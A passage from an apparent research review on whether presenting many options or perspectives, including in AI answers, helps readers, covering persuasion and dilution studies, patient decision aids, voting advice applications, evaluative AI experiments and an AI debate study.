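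This is good evidence against the simple view that many opinions overwhelm readers. People protect themselves by stopping early. But stopping early is safe only if the first few reviews resemble the rest, and the most important objection in an AI answer on a contested question might not appear until the fifth paragraph. A reader who stops after two perspectives won't feel overwhelmed and may not realise they have missed something.

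### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

Readers who reach the end may still read superficially. Unlike a bad jam that a shopper leaves on the shelf, a weak argument can influence a reader who never examines it closely. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people examine arguments carefully if they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise, they rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are. Opinions formed through careful thought also tend to last longer and resist later persuasion better.

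In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo published their best-known test of the effect of the number of arguments. According to *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. The researchers told some students that the exam would begin the following year and others that it would begin in ten years, long after they had left.

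Students with nothing at stake agreed more when there were more arguments, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. Among students who might have to sit the exam, extra arguments increased agreement if the arguments were strong and reduced it if they were weak.

An earlier experiment produced a different pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinion more after six arguments. The others were significantly affected by the speaker's likeability but not by the number of arguments. Uninterested readers may ignore the number of arguments when an easier cue is available. In a later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, nine arguments had no more effect than three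 on either involved or uninvolved students, possibly because the topic, a final exam, made everyone diligent.

Ability matters as well as motivation. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) asked 120 students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done about it, then sorted them into three groups by the length of their lists. One or two weeks later, each student read an interview with a graduate student who was lukewarm about environmental protection. Each interview contained three arguments, either strong or weak. The arguments were either about 160 words each or about half that, with essentially the same content.

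Among the students who had listed least, the long version was clearly more persuasive. Those who read it averaged about 5.4 afterwards on a 15-point scale, where higher numbers meant less support for protection, compared with 3.9 for those who read the short version. Among the students who had listed most, length made almost no difference, but strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones (about 4.0 compared with 2.8). All three groups rated the weak arguments as less valid, so even the least informed students could apparently tell which arguments were weak, but those arguments persuaded them at least as much as the strong ones did.

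The groups were small, and the overall test of whether length affected them differently was not significant, so the results are suggestive at best. Larger studies have had mixed results testing related claims from the same theory, including the claim that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the strength of arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers a replication attempt with 2,365 participants. Participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but this effect was not reliably larger among those who enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) describes how Luttrell, Petty and Xu then found evidence for the original finding with a revised procedure. Since Petty helped to develop the theory, a successful replication by an unconnected team would be stronger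 evidence.

Better evidence on the number of arguments should arrive within a few years. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* announces a project to repeat the classic study on argument number and quality, twice exactly and twice approximately, between June 2026 and June 2029. The project's premise is that researchers have hardly replicated that study, even though it underlies common advice on persuasion.

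If the original finding holds, it should matter most for the car ban question. Someone who lives elsewhere and asks out of curiosity resembles the students whose exam was ten years away. An answer with six arguments for the ban and two against might sway this reader simply because more arguments are on one side. The experiments did not test such a mix, however. They compared nine arguments for an exam with three, and every argument in a message pointed the same way.

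### When irrelevant details weaken relevant ones

Adding material can also weaken the effect of good evidence, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) called the dilution effect. They asked people to predict a student's grades. People who learned only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions. When they also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back towards the average.

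A calculation shows why this is an error. Suppose a student is equally likely to be good or poor, and good students are four times as likely as poor ones to study 31 hours a week. If the student studies 31 hours a week, the odds that the student is good are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Keeping plants is equally common among good and poor students, so learning that the student keeps plants multiplies the odds by 1 and doesn't change them. Someone who averaged the two strengths, 4 and 1, instead of multiplying them would get odds of 2.5 to 1, or about 71 per cent.

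Nisbett and colleagues had a different explanation, based on resemblance. A student who hardly studies fits the common picture of someone with bad grades, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants fits it less well. Peters and Rothbart developed this idea in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, arguing that the effect depends on how typical the extra details are of the kind of person in question, and that suitable details can remove or reverse it.

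Laziness doesn't seem to be the cause. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 students make such predictions and led half of them to expect to have to justify their views. These students diluted their predictions more than the others did. They also responded more to additional relevant evidence, so the pressure made them use more of the information without making them better at telling which parts were useful. This suggests that motivated readers may not cope well with a long answer. Having something at stake protected people in the exam study from relying on the number of arguments, but taking the task seriously made people in this study more vulnerable to padding.

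However, the dilution effect may be less reliable than it once looked. Tetlock and Boettger had only ten students in each condition. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade-prediction task with 796 participants and a preregistered plan, and found no dilution. That result should count for more than the older ones, at least for predicting grades. But *The dilution effect* reports successful replications in a legal setting, where people judged witness testimony, so dilution may depend on the task.

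The dilution effect may also depend on what people assume about whoever supplies the information. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that part of the effect arises because, in ordinary conversation, listeners assume that whatever they are told is relevant. People could reasonably assume the same of an AI answer. If someone asks whether cloth masks filter less well and the answer includes a paragraph on how comfortable cotton is, they may suppose that comfort has some bearing on filtration and become less sure of a fact that the evidence supports. The legal replications count somewhat against this explanation, because the researchers designed them to minimise conversational cues.

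### What studies of AI answers have tested

A few recent studies test something closer to reading an AI system's answer. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) compared people who saw one response from a language model with people who saw many. Those who saw many did not report significantly more mental load on a standard questionnaire. The researchers argued that engaging with several responses would still take more effort, and suspected that many participants had not done so. If so, those participants behaved like Kwon and colleagues' shoppers, who coped with thousands of reviews by ignoring nearly all of them.

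People can also feel overwhelmed without doing worse. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who wrote essays with two AI assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused than people who had one or none. But their essays were not significantly worse than those written with one assistant, and were better than those written without help.

Neither study isolates the number of perspectives. Several responses from the same model may repeat one view in different words, and a second assistant adds another conversation to manage as well as another source of ideas. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, does measure perspectives, by counting how many kinds of viewpoint people considered in a dilemma, such as those of customers, employees and regulators. But the researchers stressed that a higher count doesn't imply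 a better decision, and the study was not designed to establish cause and effect.

A direct test would give readers one, three or six distinct perspectives in the same number of words, then check what they believe about masks, whether their choice of knee treatment fits their values, or how well they can explain the dispute over cars. It would also need to vary how many arguments each side gets and whether some of the material is irrelevant. Without such a test, predicting that a knee patient will put off the decision after reading seven views means extrapolating from studies of chocolates and coffee. Predicting that a curious reader will side with the longer list of arguments about cars also means extrapolating, in this case from studies of one-sided messages.

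## Decision aids that set out every option

The largest body of research on giving people every option, with the case for and against each, comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are pamphlets, videos or websites for people whose best treatment depends partly on what they care about. According to Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, an aid states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which features matter most to them. Patients use it to supplement a consultation.

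### An aid for a torn meniscus

A decision aid for someone with a torn meniscus could begin by listing three options: have surgery now, start with exercises, or leave the knee alone for the time being. The list itself can be useful because patients who see surgery as the obvious repair may not realise that they have a decision to make. It should include leaving the knee alone because that option also has benefits and harms.

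The next part compares the options using frequencies. The figures in this example are fictitious.

| Out of 100 people | Exercises first | Surgery now | No treatment for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have little pain after two years | 70 | 72 | 55 |
| Have a complication from surgery | 1 | 3 | 1 |

One person in each of the groups without immediate surgery has a complication because some people in those groups have an operation later. Since every number is out of 100, the patient can see that immediate surgery relieves pain in two more people than exercises do and causes complications in two more. With a phrase such as "a small risk of complications", the patient would have to guess how large the risk is.

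The last part is values clarification, or working out what matters to the patient in this decision. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes implicit methods, such as encouraging patients to think about what matters to them, from explicit ones, which require them to do something. Patients might rank the features of the treatments, divide a fixed number of points between them, or mark which pros and cons are important.

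One explicit method, multicriteria decision analysis, also calculates how well each option fits the answers. Suppose a patient gives pain relief 60 per cent of the weight, avoiding an operation 30 per cent and low effort 10 per cent. If exercises score 8, 8 and 2 out of 10 on these features, their total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Surgery, with scores of 8, 0 and 5, gets 5.3, and no treatment, with 4, 8 and 10, gets 5.8. Another patient could agree on every fact but give low effort 60 per cent and the other features 20 per cent each. That patient would have good reason to choose differently, because the totals would be 4.4 for exercises, 4.6 for surgery and 8.4 for no treatment.

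### What 209 trials found

Cochrane published its first review of decision aids in 2003 and has updated it several times. The 2024 edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 71 decisions across 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of a clinical guideline, material on an unrelated topic, or nothing.

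| Outcome | Aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 |
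| Conflict from unclear values | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 |
| Regret | No clear difference (1.23 points lower) | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 |

The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence high for every outcome in the table except the match with values, where they rated it moderate.

The figures of 1.94 and 1.75 are risk ratios, which compare the share of people with an outcome in each group. The number of extra people with the outcome depends on how common it is with usual care, and the two baselines used here are assumptions. If 40 of 100 patients receiving usual care chose a treatment that matched their informed values, a ratio of 1.75 would mean that 70 of 100 did so with an aid, with a confidence interval from about 58 to 85. If only 20 of 100 did so with usual care, the aid would raise the number to 35.

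Earlier editions of the review found that decision aids left fewer patients undecided, whereas choice overload would predict more deferral when patients see all their options. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 trials and found a risk ratio of 0.59 for remaining undecided. If 30 of 100 patients were undecided after usual care, about 18 would be undecided after using an aid. The aids did not appear to make patients more anxious either. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) again found fewer undecided people in the groups with an aid.

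Aids can also change what people choose. In the 2017 edition, people who used aids were somewhat less likely to choose major elective surgery over more conservative options (a ratio of 0.86), though the result was statistically significant only after the reviewers removed a trial on preventive breast removal. If knee patients responded similarly, and 50 of 100 would otherwise have an operation, about 43 would have one after using an aid. The change would help the other seven if they had misunderstood what surgery could do, but harm them if the aid had frightened them away from an operation that suited them.

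The evidence has other weaknesses. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the result on values, which is arguably the most important for a personal decision. Patients can usually tell whether they have received an aid, which could affect how informed they say they feel but is less likely to explain a higher score on a knowledge test. The lack of a difference in regret is hard to interpret because a patient can choose well and still regret the choice if the operation goes badly.

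### Which part of an aid helps

A decision aid differs from usual care in several ways. It states the decision to be made, adds information, often quantifies the outcomes, presents the options side by side and includes questions about the patient's values. Any of these could explain why patients do better. Where usual care included no information, a gain in knowledge is to be expected. The trials therefore do not show that patients benefit from seeing seven treatments instead of two.

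Many decision aids include fewer than seven treatments. *An Autonomy-Supportive Online Decision Aid to Assist Smokers*, the plan for a trial of an aid for people who want to stop smoking, notes that many aids focus on a rather small set of options. There are more ways to get help with quitting, so the designers had users narrow the list intuitively before the values exercise, partly to prevent choice overload. The success of decision aids therefore doesn't rule out that long lists are a burden.

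Trials comparing detailed aids with simpler ones come closer to testing how much patients can take in. In the 2014 edition, Stacey and colleagues pooled 19 of these comparisons and found that people given the more detailed aid scored 5.52 points higher on knowledge. This suggests that the simpler aids had not reached the limit of what most patients could process. But a detailed aid may describe the same two treatments at greater length rather than add options, and a patient who knows more does not necessarily choose better. The reviewers concluded that little was known about how much detail an aid needs to improve the choice itself. Later editions do not resolve this, because the 2017 edition removed 28 trials comparing detailed and simple aids and the 2024 edition considered only comparisons with usual care.

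The values exercise seems to help, but less than the results for whole aids might suggest. Witteman and colleagues collected trials that tested an explicit values exercise separately from the rest of the aid. With the exercise, about four fewer people in 100 made a choice that conflicted with their values. The exercises also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations. Multicriteria decision analysis produced the best match between values and choices.

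Four people in 100 is far fewer than the 15 or 30 in the examples above, though the figures come from different trials and are not directly comparable. Some measures count a choice as a match only if the patient also has enough knowledge, so better information can raise the score even if patients are no clearer about their values. Still, the gap suggests that information may account for much of the aids' effect.

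Patients may also benefit from a values exercise without noticing. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which patients rate sets of treatment features and each question depends on their earlier answers. The method improved the match between choices and values, but patients did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted.

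Comparing an aid with other written information is a tougher test than comparing it with nothing. In *Individualized decision aid for diverse women with lupus nephritis (IDEA-WON)*, women with a kidney disease caused by lupus received either a decision aid or a standard pamphlet. Decisional conflict, measured on a 0 to 100 scale, fell by 21.8 points with the aid and 12.7 with the pamphlet. Afterwards, 22 per cent of the women given the aid still had clinically significant conflict, compared with 44 per cent of those given the pamphlet. The researchers tested whether better knowledge or clearer choices explained the aid's advantage and found no significant evidence for either.

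To isolate the effect of the number of options, researchers would have to vary that number and keep the rest of the aid the same. Griffith, Lewis and colleagues (2008) did this in a pilot trial, *The effect of offering different numbers of colorectal cancer screening test options*. Adults who were overdue for bowel cancer screening saw a version of the aid with either five options or only the two that people chose most often. A full-sized trial of this kind for knee treatments, with the match between choices and values as its main outcome, would be more informative on this question than another comparison with usual care.

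*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* tested whether doctors who see several alternatives keep the existing treatment plan, as they might if the choice overwhelmed them. Offering several suitable alternatives instead made them much more likely to leave the existing plan. Random choice may explain part of this, since a doctor picking at random would leave the existing plan more often with a longer list, though the researchers excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. Doctors are also used to such decisions, and familiarity was the best-supported protection against overload in the research on shopping.

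### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application is a decision aid for elections. It is a website or app that asks voters what they think about a list of policies and shows how closely each party agrees with them. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

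The researchers' own application, WhoGetsMyVote, has 25 policy statements, each with five possible answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement. It counts the steps between the voter's answer and the party's on each statement, then combines these distances. If a voter completely agrees with closing the city centre to cars and a party is neutral, they are two steps apart. The voter sees a bar chart of five to seven parties, with the closest at the top. The chart shows how close the parties are but not their reasons, so it presents them more as options than as perspectives.

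Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* combined 55 effects from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Overall, the odds of voting were 1.87 times as high among users of these applications as among non-users. If 70 of 100 non-users voted, about 81 of 100 users would vote. Users' odds of changing their vote were 1.44 times as high. The evidence on knowledge of the parties' positions came from only four studies and was weak, with a partial correlation between use and knowledge of 0.09 and a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.18.

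However, people who use these tools tend to be more interested in politics, so they might have voted anyway. In experiments that randomly assigned people to use an application, or randomly chose whom to encourage to use one, the odds ratio was 1.24 for turnout (0.90 to 1.72) and 1.04 for changing one's vote (0.87 to 1.25). With the same baseline of 70 voters in 100, the turnout result would mean about 74, though the data are compatible with anything from 68 to 80. The large effects in the other studies are probably due in large part to who chose to take part.

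More recent experiments also suggest that earlier ones measured the wrong thing. A voting advice application could persuade one voter to switch parties and reassure another in their current choice, so its average effect on switching could be zero even if both voters benefited. *Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) studied 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France during the 2024 European elections. Being offered an application had no significant effect on turnout, on how often people switched parties, or on their political knowledge several weeks later. But among users, a party that only just reached the top of someone's list was 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to get their vote than one that only just missed it.

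Frese and colleagues conclude that the application helped people make better-informed choices, but their method also supports a less favourable reading. They compared parties whose agreement with the voter was almost the same, such as 71 and 70 per cent. If being listed first wins a party extra votes in such cases, some voters are responding to the ranking itself and not to a meaningful difference in policy. The effect did seem stronger when the top two parties were ideologically far apart, but those voters arguably had even more reason not to rely on a one-point difference.

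Germann and colleagues measured more directly whether people learned what the application had told them. During the 2024 British election campaign, they assigned half of 3,350 people to use WhoGetsMyVote, and nearly all of them did. Right afterwards, users rated their closest party 1.2 points nearer to their own views, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people in the other group did. After the election, the difference was still 0.4 points. As in the research on choice overload, the effect on voting depended on whether people already had clear preferences. Undecided people who used the application were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for their top match, while decided voters hardly changed.

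Germann and colleagues found no effect on turnout either. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021), which used the gradual introduction of an application called smartvote across Swiss cantons, also found no effect on turnout, but voters became more likely to split their ballots and pick individual candidates. These findings don't suggest that comparing several parties overwhelmed people so much that they stayed at home, but the applications did most of the comparing for them.

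### Evidence without a recommendation

A ranking or recommendation makes many options easier to handle, but people may follow it without thinking. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed AI tools that would let users weigh the options themselves. He describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, without recommending anything. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

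Part of Miller's argument is that a recommendation can make people fixate on one answer, so that they look only for reasons to accept or reject it. They may then follow AI advice when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). Miller draws on a theory that experienced decision-makers use intuition to narrow the possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each one that remains. He concludes that an AI tool should help with that process instead of replacing it.

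When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This preference is weak evidence that Prudence would help them, and people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work involved. Miller cites experiments in which making people think before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, but participants liked these designs least.

He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. The knee decision fits this description well, but the mask question does not. It has a fairly clear answer, and listing points for and against without stating that answer could create a false balance.

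### Two experiments, two results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer.

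The AI gave each piece of evidence a weight. It divided how likely a feature is if the hypothesis is true by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false, then took the logarithm of that ratio. If 60 per cent of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20 per cent of other houses do, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so a fireplace supports a high price. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, so showing the weights could in principle protect people from the dilution effect.

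Participants who saw evidence for every price had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. They scored 0.27, compared with 0.29 for those with a recommendation and 0.30 for those with a hidden answer. They agreed with the AI on 53 per cent of the houses it got wrong, compared with 74 per cent in the recommendation group. But they also disagreed with it on more of the houses it got right, 24 per cent compared with 18 per cent. Considering all three prices took no longer than considering one.

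These results partly reflect how often the AI was wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that it failed on six of the 12, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If a mistake means either following a wrong answer or departing from a right one, then at the rates in the experiment, an AI that was right about 50 of 100 houses would lead to about 46 mistakes with a recommendation and 39 with evidence for every price. An AI that was right about 90 would lead to about 23 mistakes with a recommendation and 27 with the evidence. The two designs would lead to equally many mistakes at an accuracy of roughly 76 per cent. People would probably trust a better AI more, which could shift that point, but the advantage of withholding a recommendation should shrink as AI systems improve.

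Evidence can also mislead people even without a recommendation. Le and colleagues asked a separate group of 95 people to explain their decisions. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, but the correct answer was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. The evaluative group could click to see evidence for and against. Other groups saw the evidence directly, a recommendation, both or neither. Participants also rated how demanding the task was, using a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 1.

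| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 | 0.275 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.270 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 | 0.280 |

The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 per cent. However, neither the Brier scores nor the load ratings differed significantly between groups. The only clear difference was that people with evidence took about 10 to 16 seconds longer per estimate than those without it, though they apparently didn't find the task much more demanding.

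One possible reason is that only 63 per cent of the evaluative group opened both sides for every individual. Like the shoppers who read only a handful of reviews, the others may have missed something that would have changed their minds.

Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default and used six features, while Kornowicz used 20. Kornowicz's AI was also more accurate than Le and colleagues' AI was on the selected houses. It would have been right about 15 of the 20 individuals from whom he drew the cases, or 75 per cent, which is close to the accuracy at which the calculation above predicts no advantage for either design. Neither result is much evidence about disputes over values, since every question had a correct answer.

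### Language models as sources of evidence

The AI systems in both experiments were simple statistical models that produced a bar chart of features, and Kornowicz used a language model only to turn the numbers into text. Later studies give language models a larger role. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's written analysis to an AI's recommendations about people's income and their risk of reoffending. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly between the three versions tested, two of which included the analysis. This result counts against the hope that clear prose alone will make people weigh evidence carefully, but it doesn't refute Miller's proposal, because participants still saw a recommendation.

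*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) is a long-running case study of evaluative AI in hospitals. The system gives clinicians evidence for and against and leaves the judgment to them. The researchers argue that the usual practice of recommending an answer and defending it leads people to accept the answer unquestioningly or reject it outright. A case study can show how such a system fits into clinical work, but without a comparison group it can't show that clinicians make better decisions with it.

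For factual questions such as the one about masks, the source of the evidence may matter as much as its content. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier work in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed their sources. Its own experiment showed participants evidence without information about the sources' credibility, to limit the influence of familiar names. This tests more cleanly whether people can use the content, but someone comparing a laboratory measurement of cloth masks with a manufacturer's claim would usually want to know the source of each.

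## Arguments for opposing answers

Most of the AI tools that withheld a recommendation showed people evidence as weights in a chart. Someone who asks a chatbot about masks or car bans is more likely to read prose arguments for and against an answer. Whether reading them helps depends partly on how people treat arguments they disagree with, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

### Reading evidence on both sides

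For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Every student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers swapped these methods between students so that neither conclusion always came with the better method. Students saw the results first, then the details, criticisms and replies, and rated each study from −8 to 8.

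Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its own view. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 on average and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. People accept evidence they agree with at face value and look for faults in the rest, which psychologists call biased assimilation. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 further against it. If AI answers had the same effect, an answer that gave both sides of the dispute over car-free centres would leave each camp more entrenched.

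After seeing only a study's results, both groups of students reported moving toward its findings. They returned to their own side after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them grounds to dismiss findings they disliked. A long AI answer with a caveat for every claim might also give readers grounds to dismiss the claims they dislike.

However, the evidence that people became more extreme is much weaker than the evidence that they rated the studies unevenly. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and found the same pattern in both the ratings and the self-reported changes. But the original experiment had no comparison group that read different evidence, and it relied on people's own impressions of how much they had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarisation.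 When they randomly varied how much evidence for and against the death penalty people read, the views of both supporters and opponents shifted in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also concluded that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

People can think poorly of an argument and still shift their views towards it. This supports including opposing views in answers, because readers can learn from arguments they don't like.

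Uneven scrutiny is still a problem. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. They examined these opposing arguments carefully but were less critical of the ones they agreed with.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that two groups can move apart even when both evaluate evidence without bias. Suppose one reader has good reason to trust comparisons between neighbouring states, and another has good reason to trust trends over time. If two studies using these methods have opposite results, each reader should give more weight to the study whose method they trust, and the two readers may end up further apart.

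### Considering the opposite

One remedy for uneven scrutiny is to make people examine both sides equally hard. For example, a death penalty supporter who praises a study's method could ask whether he would still praise it if the study had found the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this on two tasks, reading evidence about social issues and checking an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased.

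Asking people to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do, whereas people who think they are already being fair have little to change when asked to be fair. The version with altered materials is closer to an AI answer because it put the opposite possibility in front of participants, so they didn't have to remember to look for it.

Axt and To (2024) write in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, that considering the opposite may work partly by making people less certain. But less certainty can harm people who are right. Someone who correctly believes that most cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones could lose some justified confidence after reading a skilful case for the opposite.

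Reducing bias also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* describes an experiment in which 293 people judged the guilt of an innocent suspect. The researchers encouraged some to try to falsify their beliefs instead of confirming them, but this did not make their judgments more accurate. The researchers suspect that their instructions were too brief to disrupt an entrenched habit.

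### When counterarguments are hard to think of

Considering ten opposing arguments can be worse than considering only a few. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports this result from two experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known.

In the first experiment, 56 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed two or ten ways the losing side might have won, and estimated how likely that outcome had been. A comparison group that did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55 per cent chance on average. Students who listed two ways gave an average of 45 per cent, which was not reliably different, and those asked for ten gave 24 per cent.

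Students asked for ten thoughts produced about seven on average, so they had considerably more reasons to think that the loser could have won. But they struggled to find those reasons, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many.

In the second experiment, 79 students estimated the chances of the side that had won. It added a group that knew the outcome but listed nothing.

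| Group | Estimated chance of the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed no alternatives | 58% |
| Knew it, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

For the group that didn't know the outcome, the figure is the estimated chance of whichever side the question named. Students asked for ten alternatives rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two. Listing ten made the bias worse than listing none. Listing two didn't reliably reduce it, with an estimate of 54 per cent compared with 58 per cent for listing none. With only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

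A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports the difficulty explanation. People who listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently also became more biased, except when they attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. If the counterarguments themselves had increased the bias, it should not have mattered how people explained the difficulty.

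The difference between reading an argument and coming up with one matters for the design of AI systems. A chatbot that asks users for ten objections to their own view could strengthen that view, because users may struggle to think of so many. Supplying the objections is less likely to have this effect, though a dense or badly written list might feel difficult to read.

Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared reading and writing more directly. They gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and tested ways to remove its lingering influence on their opinions. Reading supplied counterarguments had a very large effect, while writing an explanation of why the opposite might be true had a medium one. Reading also took less time and mental effort. The supplied arguments may have been better than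 the ones people wrote, but a capable language model's arguments would often be better too.

### Two AI advisers against one

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hearing an AI argue each side helps people judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The experiment comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do.

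The 68 participants lived in the United States. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true and reported their confidence, went through three rounds of argument in which they could question AI advisers, and then judged the claim again. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single copy argued for one side in another 448. The advisers in both versions had relevant sources to cite.

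| Participants' prior views | Two opposing advisers: correct before and after | One adviser: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Two opposing advisers improved accuracy by about seven percentage points among both participants with mainstream views and sceptical ones. A single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate. After the sessions, accuracy was 15.2 points higher with two advisers than with one among mainstream participants, and 4.7 points higher among sceptical ones. The 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant, and a test of whether the advantage differed between the groups was not significant either.

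Mainstream participants seem to have lost accuracy mainly by giving up correct answers. When a single adviser wrongly argued against a correct first answer, 39.5 per cent of them ended with the right answer, compared with 60.9 per cent of sceptical participants. Mainstream participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of all their sessions with one adviser and 8.6 per cent of those with two. An opposing adviser can point out the flaw in a misleading argument before the reader accepts it.

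The benefit was especially clear for people who were right but unsure. Among correct, low-confidence first answers, 40.7 per cent became wrong after one adviser, compared with 11.8 per cent after two. For people who were wrong and very confident, one adviser corrected more answers than two did (41.9 per cent against 33.3 per cent), although this difference could be due to chance. Hearing both sides may be better at protecting true beliefs than at correcting firmly held false ones.

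Participants with two advisers were also better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for those with one. Those with one adviser would have scored better by always answering 50 per cent. Participants were overconfident in both versions, particularly when they were more than 80 per cent sure.

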